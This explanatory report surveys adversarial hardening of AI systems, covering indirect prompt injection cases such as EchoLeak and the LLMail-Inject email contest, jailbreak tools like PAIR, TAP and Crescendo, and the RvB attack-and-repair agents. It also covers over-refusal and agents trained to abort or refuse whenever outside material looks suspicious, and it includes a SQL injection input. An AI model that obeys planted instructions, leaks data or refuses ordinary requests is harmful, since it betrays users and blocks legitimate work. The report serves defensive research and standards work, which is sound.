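# Continuous adversarial hardening of AI systems: the lack of a unified framework and attempts to automate the work

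## What a hardening loop is and why AI systems need one

Hardening an AI system means attacking it on purpose and repairing the weaknesses that the attacks expose. A hardening loop repeats this cycle and checks each time that the repair has not broken something else. Security engineers call the people or programs that attack a system the red team, and those that repair and defend it the blue team. The systems being hardened are mostly large language models, which generate text by predicting the next fragment from the text so far, and agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a mailbox or a web browser.

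*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identified "the lack of unified frameworks for dynamic, iterative adversarial adaptation hardening" as a critical gap in AI security. It argued that research on attack and defence is largely separate, and proposed a method in which two AI agents take turns attacking and repairing.

Two kinds of attack recur in this report. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in a model's input, and it is indirect when it sits in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that the two need different defences. The model only has to refuse a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker. In an indirect injection, the user has asked for something harmless, so the agent has to ignore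 the planted text while still using the material around it.

Indirect prompt injection already affects commercial products. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents, leak private data without a click from the victim. When the user later asked Copilot for something sensitive, the answer included an image whose web address carried the data out. Copilot already had a classifier to detect injected instructions. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it and reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Criminals now use the technique. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October on a campaign whose messages contained a lure for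 the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. Barracuda, the security firm that analysed the campaign, did not say how widespread it was.

### One email assistant, attacked and repaired

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that comes close to a complete cycle. A simulated user asked an email assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. A contestant could place one email in the mailbox, and succeeded if the assistant then sent a message the user had not requested, with the required content and to the required address. One successful email reads like a note from a harried colleague. "Nate" asks whether the recipient has sent the confirmation yet, mentions an angry boss, suggests using "that cool tool you have available to you" and offers pizza and beer.

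A full cycle on such an assistant has six steps:

1. Find attacks.
2. Judge which of them succeeded.
3. Repair the system.
4. Attack the repaired system afresh.
5. Check that the old attacks now fail and that ordinary use still works.
6. Decide whether to release, repeat or stop.

The list is this reference's own yardstick for comparing cases, not a published standard.

To find attacks, the organisers opened the contest to the public, and between December 2024 and February 2025 contestants made 370,724 submissions. They attacked versions of the assistant with different defences: a text classifier, a second language model prompted to flag injections (the "LLM judge"), a detector called TaskTracker that checks the model's internal activity for drift, a way of marking email text as data, or all of these combined. An attack is adaptive if the attacker knows the defence or revises the attack after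 seeing how the defence responds, and the contestants did both. In a static attack, the attacker writes the attack in advance and does not change it in response to the defence.

The distinction greatly affects results. On earlier benchmarks, which mostly use fixed templates, OpenAI's GPT-5 acted on at most 0.2% of injections. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the contest's human-written emails, it acted on about 22%. The replay was still a static test because nobody had tuned the emails against GPT-5, so a live attacker would presumably do better.

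Success was easy to judge here because a program could check whether the assistant had called its email tool with the right arguments. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate depends a good deal on what is counted. Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase succeeded from end to end, but about one in six of the teams that tried to extract a profit forecast from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, eventually succeeded even with all the defences in use at once.

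The organisers then repaired the assistant by updating the classifier, moving TaskTracker to newer models, rewriting the LLM judge's prompt, giving the assistant more defensive instructions, stripping out special formatting markers and adding a blocklist of first-phase attacks and paraphrases of them. A second phase in March and April 2025 drew 90,916 submissions. None beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were in place, though a leaderboard from that phase shows that three teams beat the same defences on Phi-3, a weaker model. It is unclear how much the repairs helped, because the second phase used only the two simpler mailbox set-ups. The organisers also made all the changes at once, so Abdelnabi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each one contributed.

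In a replay of the old attacks, the updated text classifier caught 67.8% of the first-phase emails that had triggered the sending tool, compared with 60.4% for its predecessor, so about a third of these known attacks still got past it. It caught only 48.7% of second-phase attacks. TaskTracker did better on the later attacks, which suggests that a score on old attacks can be either too high or too low to predict how a defense will do on new ones. This is a reason to use held-out attacks, which the blue team keeps out of the repair step and uses only to test the result.

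The other half of the fifth step is checking that the repair has not broken ordinary uses that worked before, which engineers call regression testing. In AI systems, a common problem is over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests. On 1,000 ordinary workplace emails from the energy company Enron, no single defence flagged more than 5.7%, but the stack flagged 10%. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider that too high for deployment without further calibration. The contest ended there, but a developer with a product to ship would have needed another round.

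### Where a repair can go

A developer can make a repair in four places, and they fail differently.

- The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine every output. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Meta SecAlign, a model trained in this way against prompt injection, acted on fewer than 5% of the attacks in earlier benchmarks but on 32% of the contest's emails.
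- The model's instructions are text that the developer places ahead of the user's request. The contest organisers used them to mark where emails begin and end, and to tell the model not to follow anything inside. Such changes are cheap and quick, but nothing forces the model to comply.
- A guardrail is a filter or rule set outside the model that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. In the contest's first phase the detectors flagged about 21,400 submissions in which the model had made exactly the call the attacker wanted. The model remained open to those attacks while the system as a whole withstood them. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, draw the same line when they treat robustness as a property of the model and safety as a property of the system.
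- The surrounding code and permissions decide what the model's output can bring about. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, passes on a simple rule: a model that is processing somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to privileged tools. The limit holds even when the injection fools the model, at the price of a less useful assistant.

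### Why patching software is a poor guide

David C's comparison is with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs there as a command. Programmers have an exact remedy. With parameterised queries, the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains. A language model has no such boundary. Developer's instructions, user's request and stranger's email all arrive as one run of text, and the model predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fix prompt injection in the way programmers fixed SQL injection, and warns against blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase without end. (The contest's blocklist tried to meet this objection by covering paraphrases, which narrows the gap without closing it.)

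The test is also less exact than it is for software. A software flaw often comes with an input that reproduces it, and after the patch that input either works or does not. The email contest had a similarly clear test only because the attacker's goal was a specific tool call. Deciding whether an answer to a jailbreak is harmful takes judgement, and developers usually leave that to another language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such automated judges with 6,642 human-verified labels on responses to attacks, and found them on average only slightly better than chance. Some attacks benefited from the judges' errors. Best-of-N, for example, tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful, so it tends to collect the judge's false alarms. The human labellers saw only responses that an initial automated judge had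 marked as harmful, so the labels are useful for measuring false alarms but provide little information about missed harm. False alarms are still a problem in a hardening loop, because the blue team works on failures that did not happen and an automated red team learns to fool the grader.

Retraining a model can also have wider effects than patching a program. A patch may change only a few lines. It can still break things, which is why regression tests exist, but an engineer can usually say which functions it touches. Retraining changes weights that the model uses for everything. He and colleagues warn that an agent trained with a single score for a whole task can learn to abort or refuse whenever outside material looks suspicious. This lowers the attack success rate, but the agent also completes fewer tasks.

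### The adversarial training objective

Researchers on image classifiers had combined attack and repair in one formula years before email assistants existed. Tekeste and colleagues trace work on fooling machine-learning systems to spam filters in the 2000s. It spread to deep neural networks around 2014. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made adversarial training fast enough to be practical. Its fast gradient sign method works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. The researchers gave attacked and clean images equal weight in training and kept generating new attacks against the current version of the network. On handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

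Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the general objective. With $W$ for the worst loss that an attacker can cause on a single input, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W(\theta, x, y)\big], \qquad \text{where} \quad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

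Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $(x, y)$ is an input and its correct label, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The attacker changes the input by $\delta$, which must come from the set of allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer to $x+\delta$ gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss the most. The outer minimum is the repair, which chooses the weights that keep the average of those worst-case losses low.

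For a large network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the attacker could shift each colour value by at most 8 on a 255-point scale. Each image contains 3,072 such values, so there are far too many combinations to try, and the loss has many separate peaks. Their attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random allowed change, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back inside $\mathcal{S}$ if it falls outside, and repeats. It ends near a peak, with no proof that it is the highest one.

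So the measured result depends on the attack used. The same CIFAR10 network classified 56.1% of images correctly under the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty. Each figure is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better search could find more failures. The network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, while a comparable network with ordinary training scored 95.2%, another instance of the regression problem. The attack used during training also matters. When the allowed changes were large, networks trained only on one-step attacks learned to classify the images those attacks produced but showed no resistance to the multi-step attack.

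Mądry and colleagues addressed the worry about unseen peaks reasonably well by restarting the search from 100,000 random points on several images. They found peaks of nearly equal height and conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients would do much better, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist.

That answer does not work well for language. For the email assistant, $\mathcal{S}$ is any text a stranger might send. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers cannot meaningfully bound this set or even settle what belongs in it. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage produces harmful text but reveals no new weakness. Harm also has no formal loss function to use as $L$. Following the gradient works badly because text changes in whole words and characters, not in small continuous steps. Rando and colleagues judged that human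 attackers still found worse inputs than automated search did, so a low success rate for an automated attack may only mean that the program searched poorly.

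## What standards, guidance and testing tools ask for

A low attack success rate may only mean that the red team searched poorly, so a standard for hardening would have to specify how hard the red team must search and how often it must test again. Huang and colleagues are mostly right that no such standard exists. Official guidance in the United States, Britain and the European Union covers most of the six steps, but usually one at a time. One European code goes further and calls for another round when the first finds too much risk. None of these documents specifies how strong the new attacks should be.

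### NIST's taxonomy, framework and overlays

Most of the American guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. Its main document on attacks is AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). The document is voluntary and is meant chiefly to give engineers and researchers a common vocabulary, but its passages on defences also include advice on testing.

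Vassilev and colleagues suggest finding attacks through broad automated scans, targeted work by expert red teams, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They warn that these tests may miss weaknesses that an attacker with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could find. They also note that a result describes the model only at the time of the test, because attackers invent new methods and developers keep improving the model. They therefore recommend continuing to evaluate after release, but they don't specify how often to test or what events should trigger a new test.

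They come closest to asking for fresh attacks after a repair in a remark about research practice, which says that people who propose a defence should also try to break it, because many defences look very strong until somebody tries an attack the designers had not foreseen. This is good advice for a researcher publishing a new method, but a company that has just adjusted a filter gets no equivalent instruction. Trying to break one's own defence is also a weaker test than the email contest's second phase, in which outsiders attacked the repaired assistant.

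Vassilev and colleagues are more helpful on side effects. Making a model more robust often makes it less accurate, so they want researchers to measure several properties of a defence together and plot them against each other. For the email assistant, one axis would show how well the defences held and the other how much ordinary mail they flagged. If a new defence blocks more attacks but also flags more ordinary mail, neither it nor the old one is better on both measures, and somebody has to choose between them. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside how organisations should make such decisions. They also don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because they consider it too dependent on the application.

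On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor focused on agents, and it is taking comments until 18 December. The aim is still to establish a common language that later standards and practice guides can use.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) covers every kind of AI risk, from unfair decisions to security. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that follows it evaluates and documents a system's security, tests the system before deployment and regularly in operation, and decides whether deployment should go ahead. These steps outline a cycle, but the framework contains no instruction to attack a system again after it has been repaired, and the organisation sets every threshold itself. NIST is now revising the framework. The changes the White House requested in July 2025 concern references to misinformation, diversity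 and climate change, so they do not address this gap.

Two newer NIST projects could produce something more like a procedure. One of them, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026.

The other project starts from SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use for their information systems. For ordinary software, the catalogue already describes most of a loop for finding and fixing flaws. An organisation decides how often to scan for vulnerabilities and how soon it must repair them. It also scans when somebody reports a new flaw that might affect its systems, and it tests each patch for effectiveness and side effects before installing it. An overlay selects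 and adapts these controls for one type of system. NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI, including assistants built on language models, single agents and groups of agents.

Progress has been slow. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page last updated in October 2026, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. The page lists no draft for agents, where indirect prompt injection does the most damage. ("Super Intelligence" in the name is the result of a September 2026 executive order, which told agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".)

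### British and European provisions

The British government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, then turned the same principles into a European standard, EN 304 223, which is also voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. Under both, developers should test a system's security before release and supply patches afterwards. Unlike AI 100-2, both also specify when to test again. Developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security testing. The weakness of this rule is that a new filter or a reworded instruction may not count as a major update.

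The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only binding text among those discussed here. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to make them resilient to attack. This includes measures to prevent, detect and resolve attempts to corrupt the training data or fool the model with crafted inputs. The article does not specify how to test the systems. Article 55 is more specific about testing but covers only general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks. The article does not set a schedule for repeating the tests.

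The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) fills part of that gap. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory decides in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept. If an assessment finds more than that, the signatory has to hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again before it proceeds. This is a loop with a stopping rule, which qualifies the claim that no framework joins the steps. The rule is loose because each company writes its own acceptance criteria. The code is about severe harms, such as help with building biological weapons, so it would not cover an email assistant that leaks one firm's profit forecast.

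OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published its GenAI Red Teaming Guide in January 2025. The guide has no legal force. It mainly explains how to attack AI systems, and it directs testers to examine the model, the surrounding application, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour in use.

The table compares the official documents with the six steps. "Partly" means that a document covers something close to the step.

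| Document | Find attacks | Judge success | Repair | Attack afresh | Recheck old attacks and ordinary use | Release, repeat or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 (voluntary) | Recommended | Partly: no criterion | Recommended | Partly: for new defences, and by continuous evaluation | Partly: trade-offs measured together | Omitted |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) | Recommended | Organisation chooses the measures | Recommended | Partly: regular testing | Partly: monitoring in use | Recommended, with the organisation's own limits |
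| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 (voluntary) | Recommended | Omitted | Recommended | Recommended after major updates | Omitted | Omitted |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (binding) | Omitted | Omitted | Required | Omitted | Partly: consistent accuracy | Omitted |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (binding) | Required | Partly: state-of-the-art protocols | Required | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| EU code of practice (binding only as a pledge) | Required | Signatory's own criteria | Required | Required if risk is too high | Omitted | Required, by the signatory's own criteria |

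No document in the table requires or recommends replaying old attacks, and none sets a limit on over-refusal. A company could therefore follow most of this guidance and still have a product that refuses far too many requests.

### What the testing tools automate

People do much of the practical work with three open-source tools: Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's garak, and Promptfoo. All three help find attacks and judge whether they succeed.

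PyRIT is a set of components for professional red teams. According to Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, it supplies collections of prompts, converters that disguise a prompt (for instance by encoding it), automated attack strategies, and scorers that grade the responses. Some strategies are adaptive. In PAIR, an attacking language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its prompt accordingly. TAP does the same along several branches and drops the unpromising ones. Crescendo begins with an innocent conversation and escalates turn by turn. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the red team also uses PyRIT to repeat attacks and estimate how often a failure occurs.

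Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe the other two, Garak and Promptfoo, in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. They work for Dreadnode, which makes a competing product, so their complaints about ease of use deserve some caution. Dheekonda also co-wrote Microsoft's account. Garak works like a vulnerability scanner. It runs dozens of categories of probe against a model, covering problems such as prompt injection and bias, and its detectors analyse the answers. With Promptfoo, the tester writes the tests in a configuration file, and the program runs them and grades the results.

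As described, none of the three makes repairs, but they can help test them. Rerunning a Promptfoo file that exposed a weakness last month is an easy way to check that the old attacks now fail. Passing that test would be little evidence that the system can resist new attacks, because the email contest's updated classifier did worse on new attacks than on old ones.

Dheekonda and colleagues automate a further step, assembling the test. A tester using PyRIT or garak has to choose attacks that suit the target, combine them with disguises and scorers, and rebuild the setup if it fails. Their Dreadnode agent does this from a plain-language description. It chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 prompt transformations and 130 scorers, runs the combination and writes a report. The tester can then ask it to try another attack or focus on areas where attacks partly succeeded. Dheekonda and colleagues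 say this reduces weeks of work to hours.

In a demonstration of Dreadnode's workflow, researchers attacked Llama Scout, a model that Meta released in 2025, with goals such as obtaining a guide to deploying ransomware. They reported an attack success rate of about 85% without writing any code. One of the most severe results came from a prompt that cast the model as a safety researcher. The 85% depends on the scorers, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives reason to doubt automated judges, so the exact figure is less informative than the drop in effort. If a competent test takes only hours to assemble, a company has little excuse for skipping one after each repair. But this workflow also ends with a report, which grades each finding by severity and links it to published frameworks, including NIST's, and someone else has to make the repairs.

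### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft was combining attack and repair before most of these documents existed. It set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a "break-fix cycle" in which several rounds of red teaming and repair continue until the system resists a wide range of attacks.

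Microsoft used it in 2024 for the safety training of Phi-3, a family of small language models. In each round, its staff prepared training examples, trained the model on them, measured it on benchmarks and had the red team attack it. The weaknesses found in one round shaped the examples for the next. This process covers the first four steps of a hardening loop and at least part of the fifth.

A later test of Phi-3.5 came close to using held-out attacks. Microsoft had safety-trained the model only in English, and the red team then also tested it in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well. The team did not know whether they would also carry over to languages with much less training text.

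The cycle is less definite about who does what and when to stop. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams design the fixes. This protects the testers' independence, but the people who best understand an attack do not design the fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a fix can introduce new risks and suggest that "purple teaming", in which attack and defence proceed together continuously, may work better than a single round of red teaming.

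Developers cannot use resistance to "a wide range of attacks" to decide when to stop hardening a model, because it is not measurable, and waiting until no attack works is hopeless. Bullwinkel and colleagues and Vassilev and colleagues both cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing some output, there is a prompt that will draw it out. Dheekonda and colleagues cite Phi-3 as an example of models that remained open to new attacks after several rounds of training. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore borrow an aim from conventional security, which is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. This stopping rule is sensible in principle, but a developer would have to estimate both the cost and the gain to apply it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues offer no method for estimating either.

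### Why a common standard is hard to write

One problem is that success means different things for different harms, so a single maximum attack success rate would have no consistent meaning across them. In one operation, Microsoft's red team found that a video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program. A specially crafted video file could make the server access internal resources. Updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network closed the flaw. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, testers do not know how often the same prompt will work, why it worked, or whether everyone would call the answer harmful. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team sent each prompt 50 times, typically mentioning people such as a secretary and a boss, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. In medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, the team found language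 models unreliable as judges and used specialists instead.

Models can also change without being retrained. Companies often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this can add weaknesses. Researchers have shown that a model can look harmless at full precision and become harmful once quantised, so a test of the original would not cover the quantised copy.

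A full standard would have to say who attacks the system again after each kind of change, and who pays for it. The developer controls the model's weights, while the company that deploys the model controls the instructions, filters and permissions around it. The organisers of the email contest, for example, could replace every filter around GPT-4o-mini but could not retrain the model. A deployer also cannot inspect weights for flaws in the way that it can audit open-source code. The British code helps a little by giving developers and system operators separate duties.

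The strongest attack tools are not public. PyRIT is, but Microsoft's red team can run it with uncensored versions of models as powerful as GPT-4, which most outsiders cannot get. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. Two companies could therefore follow the same written procedure and report the same success rate even if one had searched with much stronger tools, and a reader could not tell. Releasing the tools would make the results comparable, but it would also help attackers.

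### Whether one procedure should fit every system

Some practitioners doubt that a single procedure is desirable. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that individual frameworks are often too restrictive. They advise red teams to start from the harm a particular system could do and work backwards to the attacks, since the same model may help to write fiction in one product and summarise patient records in another. The choice of attack also depends on the model. A large model may follow instructions hidden in base64, a way of encoding text, while a small model cannot decode them, so testing the small one for that attack wastes effort. NIST similarly describes its risk management framework as voluntary and "use-case agnostic", and invites organisations to borrow as many or as few suggestions from its planned overlays as apply to them.

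This argument is persuasive against a fixed list of attacks or a universal pass mark, but much less so against a fixed sequence of steps. A hospital assistant and a fiction writer's assistant need different attacks, but after a repair both developers could be required to try attacks that were not used to make the repair, replay the old ones, count the harmless requests now refused, and write down in advance what result would let them stop. For ordinary software, SP 800-53 similarly requires an organisation to choose how often it scans but does not set the frequency. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not rule out something similar, since they list as an open question how far red teams should standardise their practices so that organisations can communicate their methods and findings clearly.

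### The White House deadlines

Outside auditors could supply some of the missing pressure. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI with the White House. Microsoft did not sign. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

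The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the controls as monitoring models' alignment so that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Jailbreaks and prompt injection are not the main focus. The phrase arguably covers an agent that opens a company's files because of a planted instruction, though the companies could read it more narrowly.

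In a hardening loop, an auditor could keep a set of attacks that the blue team never sees and run them after each repair. With confidential access, it could also check how strong a company's attack tools are, which would make success rates from different companies easier to compare while keeping the tools secret. The board committee could decide whether to release, repeat or stop, a decision that most of the guidance does not assign to anyone.

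The pledges are voluntary and do not oblige anyone to use auditors in this way. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are internal, so they may differ across the six companies. The dates are also awkward, because each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor would check.

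## RvB: two AI agents that attack and repair in turns

The testing tools leave repairs to people. Huang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tried to automate most of the cycle, including repairs. Their method, RvB (Red Team vs. Blue Team), uses two agents that take turns.

They tested RvB on a pharmacy's web application, where the final defence rate was 90%, and on a guardrail for a language model, where it was 45%. RvB looks promising for ordinary software, though the test was very small. It looks much weaker for AI systems, the subject of the paper's title.

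### Separate research on attack and defence

Huang and colleagues argue that attack research and defence research each address half of the problem. Attack researchers build agents that run penetration tests (authorised break-ins) on targets that never respond. The tests can show that a system is vulnerable now, but not how well it would withstand attack after a repair. Defence researchers build tools that repair known flaws, or filters that block known jailbreaks, and usually test them on fixed collections, so their defences rarely face an attacker who has seen the repair.

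This description is still fairly accurate. *ACEA* (2026), a September paper proposing an arena where any attacker can be tested against any defender, reviews recent automated attack systems and finds that the defender is still fixed or updated only periodically. But it also lists five methods that develop an attacker and a defender together, so the separation is no longer complete, at least for jailbreaks.

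Most of those methods retrain the models. RvB retrains neither agent, and both start each round with no memory of the last one. Only the repaired system carries over, so the next attacker faces any patched files or new filter rules. Huang and colleagues call this "externalized memory". It works with models whose weights the developer cannot change, and a person can read the patch or rule afterwards. However, anything the blue team works out but does not write into the system is lost by the next round.

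Huang and colleagues model RvB as a sequential game of imperfect information. The agents take turns, and the red team sees the current system but not how the blue team decides on repairs. The blue team sees a log of the successful attack and has to investigate the cause itself. The researchers expect this to lead the blue team to the underlying fault, because blocking only the exact input in the log would leave close variants open.

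Withholding inside information from the attacker is debatable. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a similar loop for closing loopholes in tests of AI agents, but its attacking agent can read the source code of the checker it tries to fool. The idea is that a weaker attacker with inside information can stand in for a stronger one without it. A developer hardening its own system already has that information, so withholding it from the red team seems wasteful.

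### One round against the pharmacy application

For the code experiment, Huang and colleagues installed Pharmacy Management System 1.0, a web application written in PHP, in an isolated container and selected ten known vulnerabilities in it. The red team was CAI, an open-source agent for penetration testing. The blue team was Mini-SWE-Agent, a coding agent that edits files through a command line. Both ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

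A round begins with the red agent probing the running application. One component plans an attack, another executes commands, and a third writes up whatever worked. The agent has at most 30 turns. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk report from the same laboratory, includes a sample of the log. In it, a file called removeOrder.php takes an order number from the web address and pastes it into a database command that changes the order's status. The agent supplied "1 OR 1=1" instead of a number. Since 1=1 is always true, the command applies to every order in the database. The log records the file name, the faulty code, the cause and the input that triggers the flaw.

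The blue agent receives this log and the application's source code. It finds the faulty lines, writes a patch, restarts the container, and checks that the attack now fails and the service still responds. If the first patch doesn't work, the agent can retry up to three times. The next round starts from the patched application.

This example is SQL injection, so a correct patch exists, and the agent has to apply it everywhere it is needed.

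The loop runs for at most five rounds. It stops earlier if neither agent produces a new finding, if the repair module fails, or if the number of vulnerabilities stays the same for three rounds in a row. None of these rules is based on an acceptable level of risk, and the loop could also end because the red team was too weak to find the remaining vulnerabilities.

### Measuring repairs that break the service

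An agent that has to stop an attack can always do so by deleting the feature under attack. Huang and colleagues deal with this sensibly, by recording two outcomes for each test case $i$. Let $a_i = 1$ if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $s_i = 1$ if the service still works and 0 if it does not. With $N$ test cases, their three measures are:

$$\text{DSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = 0 \text{ and } s_i = 1]$$

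$$\text{FDSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = 0], \qquad \text{SDR} = \text{FDSR} - \text{DSR}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The defence success rate (DSR) is the share of cases in which the attack fails and the service works. The service disruption rate (SDR) is the share in which the attack fails but the service is broken.

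The name of the middle measure, the "fake" defence success rate (FDSR), is confusing. Huang and colleagues say it covers only attacks that a patch stopped by breaking the application, but their formula counts every failed attack. If three of ten attacks still succeed, four fail because of sound patches, and three fail because the blue agent deleted a file the page needs, the DSR is 40%, the FDSR 70% and the SDR 30%.

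RvB's defence success rate started below that of the baseline, a group of cooperating agents with no attacker. It passed the baseline in the third round, at 80%, and reached 90% in the fifth. Service disruption stayed at zero throughout, while in the baseline it reached 60%. RvB used about 5.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), 18% fewer than the baseline's 6.3 million.

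Huang and colleagues report that the attacker also improved, citing a rise in its count of distinct successful exploits from five to seven over four further rounds. This is weak evidence, because the increase is small and a cumulative count can't fall. Huang and colleagues also use the count as a proxy for attack complexity, but it doesn't measure whether the later exploits were more sophisticated.

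### How much the 90% shows

With ten vulnerabilities, the increase from 80% to 90% presumably represents one more patched flaw. Language-model agents vary from run to run, so this could be due to chance. The difference in service disruption is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

Huang and colleagues attribute the better repairs to adversarial feedback, but the two blue teams also had different information. They say the baseline, labelled "Pure Blue" in their cost table, used more tokens because it needed broad reasoning to identify the vulnerabilities, whereas RvB's blue agent was told the file, the faulty line and a working exploit. The comparison may therefore show only that agents repair code better when they have a precise bug report. A fairer control would have given a blue agent equally good reports on all ten flaws at the start, with no further attacks. If RvB still did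 better, the repeated rounds would explain the difference.

(The scoring of the baseline, on the other hand, was generous. Huang and colleagues pooled its successes over all the rounds, so a flaw that it fixed at any point counted in its favour.)

A second doubt is whether the patches were good, since a poor patch can still pass a regression test that checks for server errors and missing interfaces. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious real-world flaws. They accepted a patch only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change the application's behaviour. Few patches met that standard. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without fixing the root cause. Those flaws were much more complex than an unfiltered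 order number, so RvB's patches may well have been better, but zero service disruption doesn't establish that.

In a loop, the next attack is supposed to catch an incomplete patch, but this works only if the red team is good. The DSR counts any failed attack on a working service as a successful defence, regardless of why it failed. Seven exploits probably cover at most seven of the ten flaws. If so, the red team failed to exploit at least three, and the DSR would count those as defended even if the blue team had not patched them.

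A separate test by Liu and colleagues indicates how often this kind of attacker misses. They ran CAI with ten models against 17 web applications, each with one real vulnerability, and allowed five attempts per target. The agent broke into ten of the 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the ten models, and eight with Gemini 3 Pro. Their results do not include Gemini 3 Flash, and the flaws were not the same as in the pharmacy experiment, but an agent that misses around half of a set of exploitable flaws can't certify that a patch works.

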